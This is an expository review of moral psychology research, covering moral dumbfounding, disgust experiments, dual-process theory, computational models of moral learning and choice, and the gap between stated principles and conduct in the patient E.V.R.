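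Royzman, Kim and Leeman (2015), in *The curious tale of Julie and Mark*, suspected that the students had good reasons, which the interviewer had stopped them from giving. They first asked 24 students to rate how believable they found the story, from 0 to 100. These students believed that the siblings would keep the secret (83 on average), but not that their relationship would be unharmed (25) or that there would be no bad consequences for the siblings or those close to them (20).

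Royzman and colleagues then interviewed 28 other students in the same way as Haidt. Of these, 21 disapproved of the siblings, and none of those who heard the counterargument changed their minds. The students had given two reasons on average, but after the interviewer declared it "a given" that no harm had occurred or would occur, they gave almost none, and 15 of the 21 said at some point that they had no strong reason and just felt it was wrong. But when the interviewer asked what they actually believed, all 21 still expected bad consequences. Those whose answers most clearly conflicted admitted that they should not have withdrawn their reasons. Most of them explained that they had felt pressed to withdraw them, or thought they were supposed to assume that the act was harmless.

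In a third study, with 53 students, Royzman and colleagues looked for people who truly had no reason to disapprove. To qualify, a student had to believe that the siblings had done no harm and that breaking a moral norm for fun is acceptable when nobody is harmed. Fourteen students met both conditions, and only four of them had said the siblings' act was wrong. In later interviews, one of the four changed her verdict, one gave up the principle about harm, and one said he had only been reporting what society thinks, which left one dumbfounded student out of 53.

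This is good evidence that Haidt's interviews exaggerated how often people lack reasons. But someone may hold a belief that would support her verdict without basing the verdict on it. McHugh, McGann and colleagues (2019), in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, make this objection to Royzman's way of counting. A student who condemns the siblings because the idea revolts her may expect harm to follow because she already thinks they did wrong. Royzman and colleagues accept this possibility but reply that she still sincerely holds the belief. That shows she is not dumbfounded, but it doesn't show what produced her judgement.

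Dumbfounding also occurs outside American universities. McHugh (2023) reports evidence of it in samples of 165 people in China, 181 in India and 264 mainly from the Middle East and North Africa, using a standardised version of the task. The philosophers Kronqvist and Elgabsi question what such tasks measure. They argue that the story requires people to think about brothers and sisters in such an unfamiliar way that it leaves them "conceptually confounded rather than dumbfounded".

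A simpler reason to doubt that dumbfounded people are judging without rules is that someone who says "it's just wrong for a brother and sister to do that" has stated a rule. She cannot justify it, but few people could say why causing harm is worse than allowing it, and we would still say that they had that principle. In Royzman's third study, the students who condemned the siblings with bare declarations like this were more likely to say, four weeks later, that breaking a moral norm is wrong even when it harms nobody. Their declarations seem to have expressed a general view and not just a passing revulsion.

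### Disgust as an experimental treatment

To test whether disgust causes condemnation, which interviews cannot do, experimenters have to change how disgusted people feel without changing what they are judging. In *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, Wheatley and Haidt (2005) told very hypnotisable people under hypnosis that they would feel a flash of disgust whenever they read a certain ordinary word. In two studies, these people then judged stories of wrongdoing more severely when the stories contained the word. The word had nothing to do with the offence, so no moral rule could explain the difference.

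Other experimenters used bad smells, unpleasant tastes, dirty rooms and film clips. Some found the same effect and others did not. In *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, Landy and Goodwin (2015) combined all the studies they could find, 50 including unpublished ones. On average, disgust made condemnation more severe by 0.11 standard deviations, a very small effect. When they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results, the estimate fell to −0.01. They regard even the uncorrected figure as an upper limit, because many of the experiments had flaws that could have produced an effect without disgust.

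Most of those experiments used acts that people already thought wrong, so they could not show whether disgust can make an innocent act seem wrong. *Incidental disgust does not cause moral condemnation of neutral actions* reports two experiments, with 87 and 510 people, that tested this. Disgust did not make neutral acts seem wrong or wrong acts seem worse. The results favoured the hypothesis of no effect, which is a stronger finding than a failure to detect one.

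These results are strong evidence against the idea that any disgust a person happens to feel influences her moral judgements. They are much weaker evidence about disgust at the act itself. A bad smell in the laboratory has nothing to do with the man in the story, and people may discount it for that reason, just as someone who knows she is irritable from lack of sleep may make allowances before complaining about her neighbour. The experiments also don't show how guilt, anger and sympathy affect moral judgement. *Bidirectional interplay of disgust and morality* (Mancini, 2025) still describes the relation between disgust and morality as unresolved, and asks whether people who call a fraud "disgusting" feel physical disgust or are only using a figure of speech.

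### Two processes

The American psychologist Joshua Greene used brain imaging to argue that people use both emotion and conscious reasoning to make moral judgements. On his account, the thought of pushing the man off the footbridge sets off a quick emotional response against hurting someone directly, while slower reasoning about the number of lives saved favours pushing him. Diverting the trolley provokes less emotion, so people usually decide by the number of lives saved. Greene calls conclusions like "it's wrong despite the benefits" *characteristically deontological* (deontological theories concern duties that hold whatever the results) and conclusions like "better to save more lives" *characteristically consequentialist*.

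According to his theory, someone who obeys "do not kill" on the footbridge is responding to an emotion, while someone who pushes is reasoning from a principle. We might expect the opposite, since the first person is following a rule.

In 2022, Bence Bago and colleagues tested part of the evidence for this theory by repeating Greene and his colleagues' experiments with about 27,500 participants in 45 countries. In the Western, Eastern and Southern groups of countries, people were less willing to approve of killing one person to save several if the killer had to use his own muscular force, such as by pushing the victim. In the earlier American experiments, force had mattered more when the death was a means of saving the others than when it was a side effect. Bago and colleagues found this again in Western countries, but their evidence from the other two groups was inconclusive because it depended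 on which participants they excluded.

Personal force has a widespread effect on people's verdicts, even though it is close to the physical contact that some of Cushman's participants rejected as a moral reason. If few people would defend personal force as a moral principle, a disposition explains the effect better than a shared belief does. But Bago and colleagues measured verdicts, not emotions, so their results don't show that the disposition is emotional.

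The link between reasoning and consequences is more doubtful. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes experiments in which thinking about the reasons for their choices made people more sensitive to moral norms, but no more sensitive to consequences. A simple version of Greene's theory would predict the opposite.

The usual dilemmas would not reveal this difference. A woman who refuses to push the man may be obeying a norm against killing, or she may dislike interfering in anything. To find out which, we would need to ask her about a case in which the norm requires her to act. We would also need cases in which pushing saves nobody, since someone who approves of pushing even then is not basing the judgement on the number of lives saved. Greene's labels describe only the conclusion a person reaches. Gawronski and colleagues, quoted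 in the *Glossary* of a course in moral psychology, argued in 2017 that nobody should call a judgement deontological without checking that it is sensitive to norms, or consequentialist without checking that it is sensitive to consequences.

Explicit rules also affect some verdicts directly. Bartels (2008) found that when people considered harmful decisions one at a time, their approval depended partly on which moral rules they endorsed and how they tended to think. When they considered two decisions side by side, the total harm affected their approval, but the distinction between doing harm and allowing it did not. The same person may therefore seem to follow rules or to minimize harm, depending on how the experimenter presents the question. A description of her ethics that mentions only one of these tendencies, and not the conditions under which it appears, will sometimes predict the wrong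 verdict.

### Norms with feeling

The philosopher Shaun Nichols gave rules and emotions different roles in moral judgement in *Norms with Feeling* (2002). He started from the observation that even young children distinguish moral rules from conventions. They think hitting another child is wrong even if the teacher allows it, but that breaking a rule about clothes is fine if the teacher says so. Nichols suggested that people treat a rule as moral when it forbids something that already upsets them, whereas many psychologists thought they do so when breaking the rule harms someone.

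To test this, he used a rule of table manners that had nothing to do with harm but was backed by disgust. In one of his stories, a dinner guest spits into his glass of water before drinking it. People judged this more serious than an ordinary lapse of etiquette, and were more likely to say it would be wrong even if the host had allowed it. Those who were less easily disgusted were more willing to let the host decide.

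On Nichols's view, neither a rule nor an emotion is enough on its own for a moral judgement. The sight of someone being sick may disgust us, but we do not think he has done wrong, because no rule forbids it. A rule about which fork to use has no emotion behind it, and a host can set it aside. If Nichols is right, we could have a complete list of someone's rules and still not know which ones she would give up if asked. Suppose the manager of the two clerks who return every wallet announces that staff may keep whatever customers leave behind. We should expect the clerk who would only shrug at a forgotten wallet to start keeping them, and the one who would feel wretched to go on returning them.

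The evidence is less decisive than the theory. Nichols compared people who differed in how easily they felt disgust, without manipulating their disgust, so they may have differed in other ways too. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2022), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between sensitivity to disgust and the severity of moral judgements, which accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation between people. The correlation also does not hold for every offence. In earlier work on the story about the brother and sister, Royzman and colleagues found no significant association between how easily people felt disgust and whether they condemned the siblings, although how much harm people expected did predict condemnation.

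### Agents and victims

In *Mind Perception Is the Essence of Morality*, Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) suggest that people judge wrongs by comparing them with a template of an agent who intends harm and a victim who suffers it. The template has no exact conditions, just as the idea of a dog also covers dogs without fur or a bark. An act can match it more or less closely, and should seem worse the more clearly the agent intended harm and the more the victim suffered.

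In a survey described by Gray and colleagues, people rated the minds of adults, babies, animals, God and other beings. Their ratings varied along two dimensions, *agency* (the capacity to plan and act) and *experience* (the capacity to feel). People held a being more responsible for its actions when they attributed more agency to it, and were more likely to think it had rights when they attributed more experience to it. They see a puppy, for example, as having rights but few responsibilities, and a company as having responsibilities but few rights.

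An intervention provides better evidence that such perceptions help to produce moral judgements. Researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt activity in the right temporo-parietal junction, a brain region people use to think about other minds. Participants then paid less attention to what an agent had intended and more to what had happened. No one would have expected this from the rule "do not harm people intentionally" alone, since the pulses presumably affected people's ability to apply their moral beliefs and not the beliefs themselves. This is a small example of Ryle's point that applying a rule requires skill.

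Moral judgements can also affect how people perceive minds. In another experiment that Gray and colleagues cite, people who had eaten dried beef attributed less of a mind to cows than people who had eaten cashew nuts did. The beef eaters may have been excusing themselves. If people see less suffering when they want to approve of an act, and more when they want to condemn it, we cannot tell from a correlation between perceived harm and condemnation which came first.

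Gray and colleagues claim that people understand all moral wrongs in terms of intention and suffering, even apparently harmless ones. Royzman's results seem to support this, since the students who condemned the siblings mostly expected someone to get hurt. However, 42 per cent of the students in his third study said that breaking a moral norm for fun is wrong even if nobody is harmed. When asked for a further reason, most of those students mentioned bad consequences in general, such as what would happen if people stopped respecting the norm. A supporter of the template can count society as the victim. But if the victim can be anyone or anything, including God or the agent himself, it is hard to imagine a moral judgement that would not fit the template. To test it, an experimenter would have to measure how much suffering people perceive before they know whether they are judging something wrong.

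### Judging a story

All these theories rest largely on verdicts about short stories, and participants do not always judge the story that the experimenter wrote. Royzman's students did not believe the harmless ending, and some of Cushman's participants assumed that the man on the footbridge would survive. A surprising verdict may come from an unusual rule, or from an ordinary rule combined with different beliefs about the facts. Experimenters can ask participants what they believe, as Royzman did, but few of the experiments included this check.

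The stories also include information that people usually have to work out for themselves, such as what will happen if Evan pulls the lever and why he pulls it. Outside the laboratory, people have to notice that something is at stake, guess what others intend and act before they know the outcome. A person with excellent principles may fail at any of these. In the lost-wallet experiment, for example, an employee had to look at the key and think about the man who was missing it. Someone who would answer correctly if a story mentioned the owner's distress might never have thought of that distress himself.

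Finally, participants are nearly always judging somebody else, with nothing at stake for themselves, and what people say about a hypothetical choice may differ from what they do in a real one. Of three people who call an act "forbidden", one might feel terrible after doing it, another might do it happily if nobody were looking, and the third might only have learned what to say. Because all three give the same rating, a researcher using only the ratings would attribute the same rule to each of them.

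## Computational models of moral choice

A computational model of moral choice takes a description of a situation and calculates how likely a person is to act or judge in each possible way. Its builder has to specify what the person has stored in memory, what she works out on the spot, and how these combine to produce an answer. The model has to represent "guilt" and "rule" as quantities, so two explanations that sound equally good in words may give different predictions.

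### Values learned from experience

In *Action, Outcome, and Value*, Cushman (2013) suggested that the two processes in moral judgement differ in what people attach value to. In one, people value kinds of act directly, such as hitting. In the other, they forecast the outcome of an act, such as a broken nose, and value that. Cushman argued against dividing the processes into emotion and reasoning, because both involve feeling and thought. Someone who would push one man to save five has to care about the five as well as count them, and someone who refuses has to take in a good deal of information, such as whether the man's death is a means or a side effect.

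Researchers who study learning from reward and punishment call the first process *model-free*, because it needs no model of what causes what, and the second *model-based*. A standard way to calculate model-free values is a formula known as Q-learning:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

- *s* is the situation the person is in, and *a* is the act she chooses.
- Q(*s*,*a*) is the value she attaches to doing *a* in *s*. The arrow means that she replaces the old value with the result on the right.
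- *r* is the reward she gets straight after the act, which is negative if the experience is unpleasant.
- *s*′ is the situation that the act leads to, *a*′ is any act open to her there, and max Q(*s*′,*a*′) is the value of the best of them.
- γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much that later value counts.
- α, between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience changes the stored value.

The part in square brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the act turned out to be worth and what the person expected. Cushman gives an example in which someone values an act at 1.3, receives a reward of 2.0 and raises the value to 1.5, correcting a little under a third of the error.

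Suppose a boy has no feelings either way about pushing other children off a swing, so his stored value for pushing is 0. He pushes a girl off and gets the swing, which is worth 1 to him. But she is crying and a teacher is on the way, and he has learned from earlier scoldings that even the best thing he can do in that situation is worth −5. If the learning rate α is 0.2 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, his value for pushing becomes 0 + 0.2 × [1 + 0.9 × (−5) − 0] = −0.7. If he does it again with the same result, the value falls to −1.26, and after ten pushes it is about −3.1.

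He has stored only that number about pushing, and nothing about the girl's tears or the teacher, so he will be reluctant to push someone off the swing even when the teacher is away. Rats sometimes behave like this. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, let it eat until it wants no more, and put it back in the apparatus. Under some conditions, the rat starts pressing the lever again even though it is full. Under others, it does not, which suggests that rats can also choose by forecasting outcomes.

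Cushman describes a similar test on people, in which he and his colleagues asked participants to perform pretend violence, such as shooting someone with a fake gun or hitting a plastic baby doll against a table. The participants expected no harm, but their blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion. The response was stronger than when they watched somebody else do the same things, or when they made similar movements that did not resemble violence. If they had only been reacting to an imagined injury, watching should have affected them as much.

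In another set of studies, people rated how upset they would be by stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife, an unpleasant but harmless act, and by seeing a footballer break his leg, a bad outcome they did not cause. Their ratings of acts like the stabbing strongly predicted whether they would condemn killing one person to save several, even when the tests were two years apart. Their ratings of outcomes like the broken leg predicted this weakly or not at all.

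Stored values would also explain why people think it worse to poison someone than to withhold the antidote, since withholding it involves no act that could carry a bad value. But an aversion to an act is not a moral judgement. A medical student may feel sick at making her first incision and still think it right to make it. As with Nichols's disgusted dinner guests, something has to distinguish the aversions that people treat as moral from the rest, and a rule could do this. The stored-value theory also implies that, other things being equal, people who have been rewarded and punished for different things will make different moral judgements, but there is little direct evidence of that.

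### A reflex that imitates a principle

Crockett (2013), in *Models of morality*, added a third process, which she calls Pavlovian. People learn what predicts good or bad outcomes, but their responses to those predictions are fixed, like reflexes. They approach when they expect something good and hold back when they expect something bad. In her model, each of the three processes gives every available act a value, and the act with the highest total is the most likely choice. She compares the processes to experts who each vote for the act they prefer.

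This would explain why people object more to pushing a man off a footbridge than to dropping him through a trapdoor with a switch. In both cases, the predicted outcome is one person dead and five alive. But most people have learned since childhood that pushing others leads to tears and punishment, and they have no such history with switches. Pushing also brings to mind a frightened face and a scream, which strengthens the reflex to hold back.

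Crockett offers an explanation of why people judge harm used as a means differently from harm that is a side effect. When people think through the consequences of an act, they follow branches, as a chess player does. Crockett suggests that when they come to something terrible, they give less weight to everything on that branch. Suppose that each life counts as 1, and that a woman halves the weight of a branch on which somebody dies. If she diverts the trolley onto a side track, the five survivors are on one branch and the death is on another, so she values the act at 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. If she drops the man through the trapdoor, his death saves the five, so they are all on the same branch, and she values the act at (5 − 1) / 2 = 2. If she didn't reduce the weight of these branches, she would value both acts at 4.

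The numbers in this example are invented, but it shows that a person could judge in accordance with the principle of double effect without representing it in any form. She would still have to work out which event causes which before she could flinch at the right event. Crockett and the supporters of moral grammar agree that people do this, but they disagree about whether people then apply anything like a moral principle.

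Crockett notes that stress makes people less willing to approve of killing one person to save several, as does raising their serotonin, a brain chemical involved in holding back from unpleasant things. Both results fit her model, but they were already known when she proposed it, and neither shows that people discount whole branches of a decision tree when they think about trolley problems. Her evidence for that habit comes from research on other kinds of choice.

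Later experiments have given the theory of stored values mixed support. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* reports that people who relied more on model-free learning to avoid harming others tended to object more strongly to harming an innocent person for a greater good. The analysis was exploratory and found a correlation of 0.37. With only 36 people in the sample, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.62.

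Fornari, Ioumpa and colleagues (2023), in *Neuro-computational mechanisms and individual biases in action-outcome learning under moral conflict*, had people learn to choose between money for themselves and electric shocks for somebody else. Suppose one option usually brings both money and a shock. A person might store a single value for it, such as +0.2, or remember separately that it brings money worth 1 and a shock worth −0.8. If the experimenter then stops paying, someone who stored separate values can change her mind at once, while someone who stored a single value has to try the option again without being paid, probably several times. A model with separate expectations described the participants' choices better. This suggests that people keep track of the harm itself and not just a general reluctance, at least while they are still learning what their acts do to others.

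People may also learn when to use each process. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* reports four experiments, with a total of 2,328 participants, in which people came to rely more on whichever had led to better results, moral rules or weighing costs and benefits. Saying that someone follows rules would then describe a disposition that experience can change, and we could not tell from a list of her rules how firmly she holds to them.

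### Rules inferred from examples

Most parents tell a child not to steal rather than waiting for him to discover by trial and error that stealing is unpleasant. Nichols, who had earlier argued that moral judgement needs both norms and feelings, argues in *Rational Rules* (2021) that children work out exactly what such a norm covers by reasoning statistically, without being aware of it. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, explains the main idea with dice. A friend has dice with between six and ten sides. She picks one at random and rolls it twelve times, and every roll is below six. Any of the dice could have produced those rolls, but it would be a strange coincidence if she were using the ten-sided one, because the six-sided die is about 460 times as likely to give that particular sequence.

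This is the *size principle*. If several hypotheses fit the examples, the examples most strongly support the one that allows the fewest possibilities. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, by Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, applies the principle to the difference between doing and allowing. Suppose a girl is learning a rule about toys on the stairs. The narrow rule is that she must not put toys there, and it covers four kinds of misbehaviour. The wide rule is that she must make sure no toys are there. It covers twelve kinds, the same four and eight more, such as walking past her brother's train without picking it up. She hears about three violations, and in each one somebody has put a toy on the stairs.

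If the examples are drawn at random from the things the rule forbids, each has a chance of 1 in 4 under the narrow rule and 1 in 12 under the wide one. For three examples, the chances are 1 in 64 and 1 in 1,728, so the evidence favours the narrow rule by 27 to 1. Even if the girl first thought the wide rule ten times as likely, she should now favour the narrow one by 2.7 to 1.

The other distinctions in the trolley stories can have the same structure. Intended harms are a subset of foreseen harms, just as stealing from one's own community is a subset of stealing from anyone. A child who hears only about intended harms should therefore infer a rule against only those. A learner could acquire something close to the principle of double effect this way, without an innate moral grammar or an emotional reaction to the harm.

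*Learning social rules* (2016), a blog post about the experiments, describes how Nichols and his colleagues tested this on adults. The participants read examples in which someone broke a rule by doing something that caused a certain outcome, and then judged which new cases broke the same rule. They counted other acts that caused such an outcome as violations, but not cases in which someone merely failed to prevent it. No one had punished them, so they can hardly have relied on a stored aversion to breaking this rule.

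*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that people needed less evidence than the size principle would suggest. A single example of an intentional violation was enough for them to infer a rule about acts, although in the case of the toys one example favours the narrow rule by only 3 to 1. People may have an innate bias towards rules about acts, but Ayars and Nichols suggest that they have learned to expect such rules because most of the rules they already know are of that kind. Similarly, someone who has opened ten bags of marbles, and found only one colour in each, needs to see just one marble from the eleventh bag to guess the colour of the rest.

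The calculation depends on how the learner gets the examples. If a parent comments on whatever the child does, the child will hear about toys being put on the stairs whichever rule the parent has in mind, so the examples are not evidence of how much the rule covers, and the odds do not change. A child who already favoured the narrow rule might still reach the right rule, but the size principle would not have justified it.

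May raises other difficulties for the model. Many of the rules people live by are wide, meaning that people can also break them by failing to act, as when they leave a debt unpaid, leave dishes unwashed or forget a birthday. A theory of moral learning has to explain how people learn these rules too. Parents seldom spell out exceptions. Children are told not to lie, and perhaps learn from experience that nobody minds a white lie. The model describes how people learn what their elders count as wrong, which makes it harder to explain how they come to disagree with their elders. May's example is the change in American attitudes to gay people, which happened in many age groups at about the same time. He thinks many people found they loved a gay son or colleague, noticed that this was inconsistent with what they believed about other gay people, and changed the belief.

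Cushman and Nichols explain the same preference for rules about acts differently, and an experiment could help decide between them. Someone could tell the girl that her cousin got into trouble for leaving a train on the stairs. If she is reasoning about what the rule covers, she should adopt the wide rule at once. If she has only learned to dislike putting toys there, the news should make little immediate difference. The test would be less clear if hearing about a punishment could also train her aversions, which Cushman thinks is possible.

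### What if everyone felt free to do that?

People can also judge acts they have never been given a rule about. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, studied acts that are harmless if a few people do them but very harmful if many do. Their main example is a new fishing hook that catches far more fish. One person using it harms nobody, but if too many people use it, the fish die out.

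In such cases, people often ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Levine and colleagues argue that we should not take this question literally, because it would then be wrong to become a dentist. A society in which everyone was a dentist would collapse. They think that people are really asking what would happen if everyone *felt free* to do it, and most people who feel free to become dentists have no wish to. What matters is therefore the number of people who would do it if they thought it was allowed. If *n* is that number and U(*n*) is the total benefit when *n* people do it, the probability that someone will judge the act acceptable is

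P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ[U(0) − U(n)] + β))

Here τ sets how strongly the consequences affect the judgement, and β sets how strict or lenient the person is when the consequences make no difference. Suppose each user of the hook gains 1, the lake can support seven users, and an eighth destroys the fish, for a total loss of 20. If τ is 0.2 and β is 0, the formula gives the results in the second column below.

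| People who would like to use the hook | If everyone felt free to | If only one person does | If all of them will anyway, and one more joins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 65% | 55% | 55% |
| 7 | 80% | 55% | 2% |
| 10 | 12% | 55% | 55% |

The other columns show the same formula's results for two rival theories. Someone who considers only the actual effect of one person using the hook will give the same answer however many others are tempted. A pessimist who assumes that everyone tempted will use the hook should object only when one more user would cause the fish to die out, since with more users than that they would die out anyway. Someone who applies an existing rule about hooks would also give the same answer whatever the number.

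Participants read about a lake with twenty holidaymakers and a man called John who wants to use a new fishing hook. The experimenters varied how many of the others were interested in using it, but made clear that none of them would. Levine and colleagues report that participants' judgements followed the pattern predicted by universalization rather than those predicted by rival accounts, and that they found evidence of such reasoning in children too. In a separate study, they asked people to choose good explanations of why various acts were wrong. For problems like the fishing hook, participants accepted "because if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" in 77 per cent of responses, and accepted that the act had harmed someone in only 20 per cent.

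Even a long list of someone's moral rules would probably not mention fishing hooks, so to predict what she would say about John, we would need to know how she makes new rules. We can describe this as an ability, or as a very general rule, "do only what everyone could safely feel free to do", which is close to Kant's. She could apply that rule without any strong feeling about hooks. Levine and colleagues do not claim that people judge everything this way. For example, it would be odd to explain why armed robbery is wrong by asking "what if everyone did that?"

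### When people accept queue-jumping

Universalization may also help people decide when to break an existing rule. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) analysed 301 people's answers about 25 reasons for jumping a queue at a delicatessen, a bathroom or an airport. One customer has dropped his soup spoon and needs another. Others want tap water or a second soda, urgently need sugar because they are diabetic, or have just fasted for a day before a medical examination.

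The share of participants who approved of jumping the queue varied gradually across the 25 excuses, and neither of two simple rules could account for this. If everyone had followed the rule "don't jump the queue", they would have rejected every excuse. If everyone had followed the rule "you may go to the front unless you want what the others are queuing for", they would have accepted some unanimously and rejected the rest. Participants also rated how each case affected the people involved, and how much worse off customers would be if everyone in that situation jumped the queue. Their verdicts correlated most strongly with the last of these ratings.

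The gradual variation is weaker evidence against simple rules than it looks, because each participant answered only yes or no to each case. If 60 per cent approve of fetching a spoon, everyone may be weighing the case and finding it close, or 60 per cent may have one strict rule and 40 per cent another. We would have to look at each person's answers separately to find out. People may also have decided first that a queue-jumper was in the wrong, and then imagined worse results if everyone behaved like him. Awad and colleagues asked half the participants for their verdicts before the other ratings and half afterwards. The order made no detectable difference to the verdicts, but the verdicts could still have influenced the ratings.

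### Rules as substitutes for bargaining

Awad and colleagues treat universalization as a way of asking what people could agree to, because someone who jumps the queue under a principle that everybody could use claims no special privilege. Levine, Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Cushman extended this idea to morality in general in *Resource-rational contractualism* (2024). In their view, the ideal solution to a conflict of interests is what the people involved would agree to if they could bargain rationally. But nobody has time to negotiate every conflict, so people use quicker methods that usually give a similar answer. They may estimate who gains and who loses, ask what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same, or follow a fixed rule.

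We can see the rule "return what is not yours" as a substitute for a negotiation that cannot take place, because the owner of a lost wallet is absent and unknown to the finder. Anyone may lose a wallet, so most people would agree to the rule in advance. Awad and colleagues give an example in which people set such a rule aside. It may be all right to take coffee from a colleague's desk without asking if you know she would consent because she will sooner or later want some of yours.

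This theory explains rules and feelings in the same way. At the most abstract of Marr's levels, a person is trying to find an acceptable agreement, and her rules and aversions are part of the procedure she uses to find it. The theory suggests that she will depart from a rule when it gives an answer that nobody involved would have accepted, and when enough is at stake to justify the effort of thinking about it. The theory is harder to apply to those who cannot bargain. Most people think it wrong to torture a stray dog, but the dog has nothing to offer in return, so someone who already cares about it must bring its interests into the agreement. A researcher could also invent an agreement to suit any rule that people happen to have.

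Kanwal and colleagues, who likewise see ethical theories as ways to save effort, represent a duty as a restriction on the acts a person considers. If she can choose among ten acts at each of four steps, she has 10,000 plans to compare. If her rules exclude half of the acts at each step, she has 625. They represent a virtue as a habit that takes her directly from the situation to an act. She learns it beforehand, with effort, and then acts without looking ahead.

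A numerical example shows how looking ahead too little can lead to the wrong choice. In a group of five people, two are extremists, two are moderates, and one is a go-between in touch with both sides. Someone in charge can punish the extremists alone, or the extremists and the go-between. Punishing all three quickly stops the extremists from influencing the moderates, but it also makes the go-between resentful, and his resentment slowly spreads through the group. The score measures how polarised the group becomes, with 0 as the best score. Over two steps, punishing all three scores −0.09 and punishing only the extremists scores −0.30. In the long run, the scores are −0.96 and −0.63 respectively. A person who looks only two steps ahead therefore wrongly chooses to punish all three, which makes the long-run score about 0.32 worse.

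The same person would choose correctly if she had a rule against punishing anyone but the extremists, because the rule would remove the tempting option. Someone who felt too sorry for the go-between to punish him would also choose correctly. Neither would have to foresee the resentment. In this model, either a rule or a disposition can replace a long calculation and make up for a bad forecast.

However, Kanwal and colleagues chose all the numbers in their demonstration and present no data on how people actually judge. They admit that their versions of the ethical theories are caricatures. They also assume that there is a correct total of welfare and that every rule approximates it. Someone who thinks punishing an innocent man is wrong in itself would deny that her rule approximates anything.

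### Guilt and fairness in a trust game

In *The computational and neural substrates of moral strategies in social decision-making* (2019), Jeroen van Baar, Luke Chang and Alan Sanfey compared two motives for repaying trust. In their game, an investor sends some tokens to a trustee. The experimenter multiplies them, and the trustee decides how many to send back. The investor believes the multiplier is always 4, but the trustee knows that it may be 2, 4 or 6 and that the investor will never find out.

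Suppose the investor sends all 10 of his tokens. He thinks the trustee will then have 40, and he expects to get half of them back. A trustee who would feel guilty about disappointing him will return 20, whatever the real multiplier is, while one who cares about fairness will return half of what she really has.

| Real multiplier | Trustee receives | Returned to avoid guilt | Returned to be fair |
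|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 60 | 20 | 30 |

When the multiplier is 4, we cannot tell the two trustees apart. When it is 2, the first trustee returns everything she has, and when it is 6, she keeps twice as much as she returns. Changing the multiplier therefore reveals a difference that ordinary trust games would not, however many were played.

Van Baar and his colleagues found that different participants consistently used different strategies. Brain activity also differed between people who avoided guilt and people who were fair, even in conditions where both would repay the same amount. This is evidence that people who do the same thing for different reasons differ in more than how we describe them. Some participants switched between the two strategies, which the researchers called moral opportunism. If the investor sent 10 tokens, an opportunist who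 always chose the cheaper strategy would return 10 when the multiplier was 2, on the grounds that this was half the total, and 20 when it was 6, on the grounds that the investor expected no more.

We could write both motives as rules, "give people what they expect" and "share equally". The guilt in the model is the difference between what the investor expects and what he gets, and someone might keep that difference small without feeling anything. The opportunist's conduct fits one rule or the other in every round, but to predict it we also need to know that she prefers whichever rule costs her less.

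### What a rule-based model missed

*Scaling up psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2020) analyses part of the roughly 40 million decisions collected by the Moral Machine, a website that asks people whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. It starts with a model that people can understand, which gives a value to each kind of character and adds a few principles, for example about pedestrians who cross illegally.

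Psychologists usually improve such a model by looking at the answers it gets most wrong. In a large collection, many of these errors are due to chance. If the model predicts that 60 per cent of people will spare the dog, and three of the four people who saw that dilemma did so, the gap is not evidence that the model is wrong. Agrawal and his colleagues therefore also trained a neural network to predict the answers. Because it learned from so many dilemmas, its predictions were a better guide to what people in general would say than the few answers to any single dilemma. Where the network and the readable model disagreed most, the readable model had probably missed a pattern. The team examined those cases, added a principle to account for them, and compared the two models again.

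The improved model included more principles about differences between the two groups of potential victims, such as age or sex. The team also used the method to find patterns, which it then tested separately. People held children less responsible than adults for crossing illegally, and their usual preference for saving humans over animals did not apply to criminals in the same way.

On the compression test, the original model was short but had too many exceptions, while the network had fewer exceptions but was far too long for anyone to learn from. Agrawal and his colleagues used the network to find clauses to add to the original model. The network is not a psychological explanation, since nothing in it has to correspond to anything in the people whose answers it predicts. The new clauses don't explain why people gave those answers either. "Save humans before animals, unless the human is a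 criminal" may be a rule that some participants would defend, or it may describe the effect of a contempt for criminals that they would be embarrassed to admit. We could start to find out by telling them that the criminal had been wrongly convicted. Either the rule or the contempt should then stop affecting their answers, but contempt might take longer to fade.

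## Stated principles and actual conduct

A person can know a moral rule, sincerely endorse it and still not act on it. A list of her principles would be a fair guide to her conduct if this happened only rarely. But some patients with brain injuries have a permanent gap between their principles and their conduct, and researchers have also found a gap in people without injuries, including professors of ethics.

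### Patients who kept their principles

The patient known as E.V.R. was a successful accountant, happily married with two children, and a leader in his community. Then surgeons removed a large tumour from above his eyes, leaving damage to the lower and inner parts of both frontal lobes. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* reports that his personality changed profoundly after the operation and that he lost respect for social conventions. According to *Executive function in high-functioning autism*, he divorced twice in two years, drifted through several jobs, and went bankrupt after joining a risky venture with a partner of doubtful reputation. His intelligence and memory were still above average.

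Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio published the case in 1985. Six years later, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio tested whether E.V.R. had lost his knowledge of how to behave. They asked him to think of ways to handle awkward social situations, predict the consequences of actions, and reason about moral dilemmas like Kohlberg's, such as whether a man may steal a drug that his dying wife needs. He did at least as well as healthy people.

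A list of the principles E.V.R. could state would therefore have been much the same before and after the operation, and would not have shown what had changed. But the change was not specifically moral. *Economic and social values in the brain* mentions that he could take hours to decide where to dine, because he discussed each restaurant's seating plan and the details of its menu. His bad decisions also hurt him at least as much as anyone else. The case shows that someone can reason well about what to do and still run his life badly, but not that E.V.R. had lost a part of the mind that deals with morals.

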